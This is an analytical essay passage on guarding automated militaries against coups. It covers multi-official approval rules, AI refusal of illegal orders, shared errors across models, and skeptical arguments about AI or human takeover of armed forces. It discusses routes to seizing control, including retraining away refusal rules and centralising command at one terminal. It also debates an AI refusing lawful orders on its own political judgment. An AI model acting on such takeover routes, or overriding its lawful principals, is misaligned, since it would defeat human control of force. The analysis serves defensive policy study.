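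Even an autocrat has one reason to want his orders to require a second person's approval, which is that he might be captured and forced to give them. When Niger's guard detained President Bazoum, holding him did not give it command of the rest of the army. If the army had consisted of machines that obeyed only Bazoum, his captors could have tried to control it by coercing him. A second official outside the palace could have withheld consent. But that official could also block the ruler at other times, so many autocrats would probably prefer more bodyguards.

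In a constitutional state where new limits on an automated army need the leader's agreement, legislators are in a stronger position to secure them before they pay for the machines. A president who already commands such an army has little reason to accept a new limit on it. Forethought adds that people who don't yet know who will hold power all have reason to want protection against its abuse. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service by itself.

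### Splitting control of the machines

Forethought's main proposal for military command is that no single person should be able to direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal chain of command, or they could require approval from several senior officials, possibly with judges able to veto them.

Requiring several approvals could slow an army's response to a real attack, but this depends on the approval rule. Suppose each of three officials has a 10 percent chance of supporting an illegal order and a 95 percent chance of being available and willing to approve a lawful one in an emergency.

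| Approval needed | Illegal order goes through | Lawful emergency order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 10% | 95% |
| Any two of the three | 3% | 99% |
| All three | 0.1% | 86% |

In this example, the two-of-three rule is better than a single commander in both respects, but only if the officials decide separately. If the president appoints all three and they do whatever the president wants, the president in effect commands alone. India's Parliament was also formally separate from the prime minister, but it approved her state of emergency in 1975.

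Deciding how much force is "enough" is also difficult. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so if five officials each controlled a fifth of the army, any one of them might still be able to seize the capital. A stricter rule for machines stationed in the capital, or for any order to enter parliament, would address this better than equal shares.

### Which orders AI should refuse

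Torges's other way to check a commander is to have the machines refuse illegal orders. Using several suppliers can weaken this check, just as dividing human forces can, because a single obedient unit may be enough to carry out an illegal order to close parliament. If each supplier's AI has a 20 percent chance of obeying, the chance that at least one will obey rises from 20 percent with one supplier to 67 percent with five whose AIs respond independently.

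A government could reduce this problem by buying from several suppliers and requiring all of their systems to refuse the same orders, but someone would then have to decide what those orders are.

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented cases to show how difficult it is to divide AI forces so that they fail independently. In the simplest, an American general called Rennick commands an automated corps. He says that foreign spies have compromised the government and orders the AI to occupy the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. Unlike a gun, the AI can understand what the order means and could refuse it.

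In the next case, Rennick has a memo from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The office concludes that the operation is lawful. The AI finds the reasoning poor but does not know that the head of the office is an associate of Rennick's. It faces a choice similar to the one Grewal's Tunisian general faced. It may help carry out a coup if it accepts the memo, but rejecting the memo would put its own view of the law above that of the proper authority.

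Asking several AI systems for a legal opinion might not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on about 90 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of them, but it was often outvoted.

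A model's confidence may not reveal a shared error either. In a small test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and did so consistently when asked repeatedly. The test used questions with agreed answers, which a constitutional crisis may not have.

Giving the AI less to judge might be safer, because a machine can check whether an order has been confirmed more reliably than it can assess a legal argument. For example, the AI could refuse to send troops into the legislature unless both a court and the legislature's leaders had confirmed the order through separate channels. Rennick's friend in one office could then not get the order through alone. The rule could fail if attackers had killed or captured the people who had to confirm the order, so it would need a list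 of substitutes.

Davidson's third case is harder because the order is legal. The army's machines obey without question, but thousands of officers each control a small part of the force. The AI is then told to connect everything to one terminal, from which one person, even a thief, could direct the whole force. An AI that refuses only illegal orders would build the terminal, but one that also refuses lawful orders because they concentrate power would be making a political decision that nobody elected it to make. Legislators could avoid leaving this choice to the AI by outlawing such a terminal in advance.

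Retraining can also remove any refusal rule. If the AI refused to close parliament, a president might order engineers to retrain it. Several people therefore have to approve software updates as well as orders to move troops. Otherwise, whoever controls the updates also controls which orders the machines refuse.

### Why seizing automated forces may be hard

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that armies will give AI enough control for this to matter soon. Steckler, a former company commander, argues against predictions that AI systems will rebel and defeat the military, but many of the same obstacles would face a human trying to seize an automated army.

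The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its weapons are locked up, need human crews and have no connection to the internet. Steckler alone was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. Steckler writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones need pilots to fly them and people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

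Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it is very unlikely to overcome all of them.

This is strong evidence that the last row of the table on Torges's army is a long way off, at least for the United States. It also shows that old equipment provides a form of containment that nobody had to design, because a hacker can't send a false update to a locked helicopter.

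But the obstacles may not be independent. A government that replaced crewed vehicles with networked robots would at the same time remove the crews, introduce a network connection, and eliminate much of the need for people at the base.

Steckler's argument also applies less well to human plotters than to rebellious machines. A general or president already has lawful authority over part of the force and, as in any coup, may need only the units near the capital.

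The size of the American military is also a poor guide to how quickly a small autocracy could automate a palace guard. The guard may have only a few thousand members, work in a few buildings and report directly to the ruler, who can pay for new equipment without asking a parliament. A ruler who began there would automate only a small part of the country's forces, but the part that matters most in a coup.
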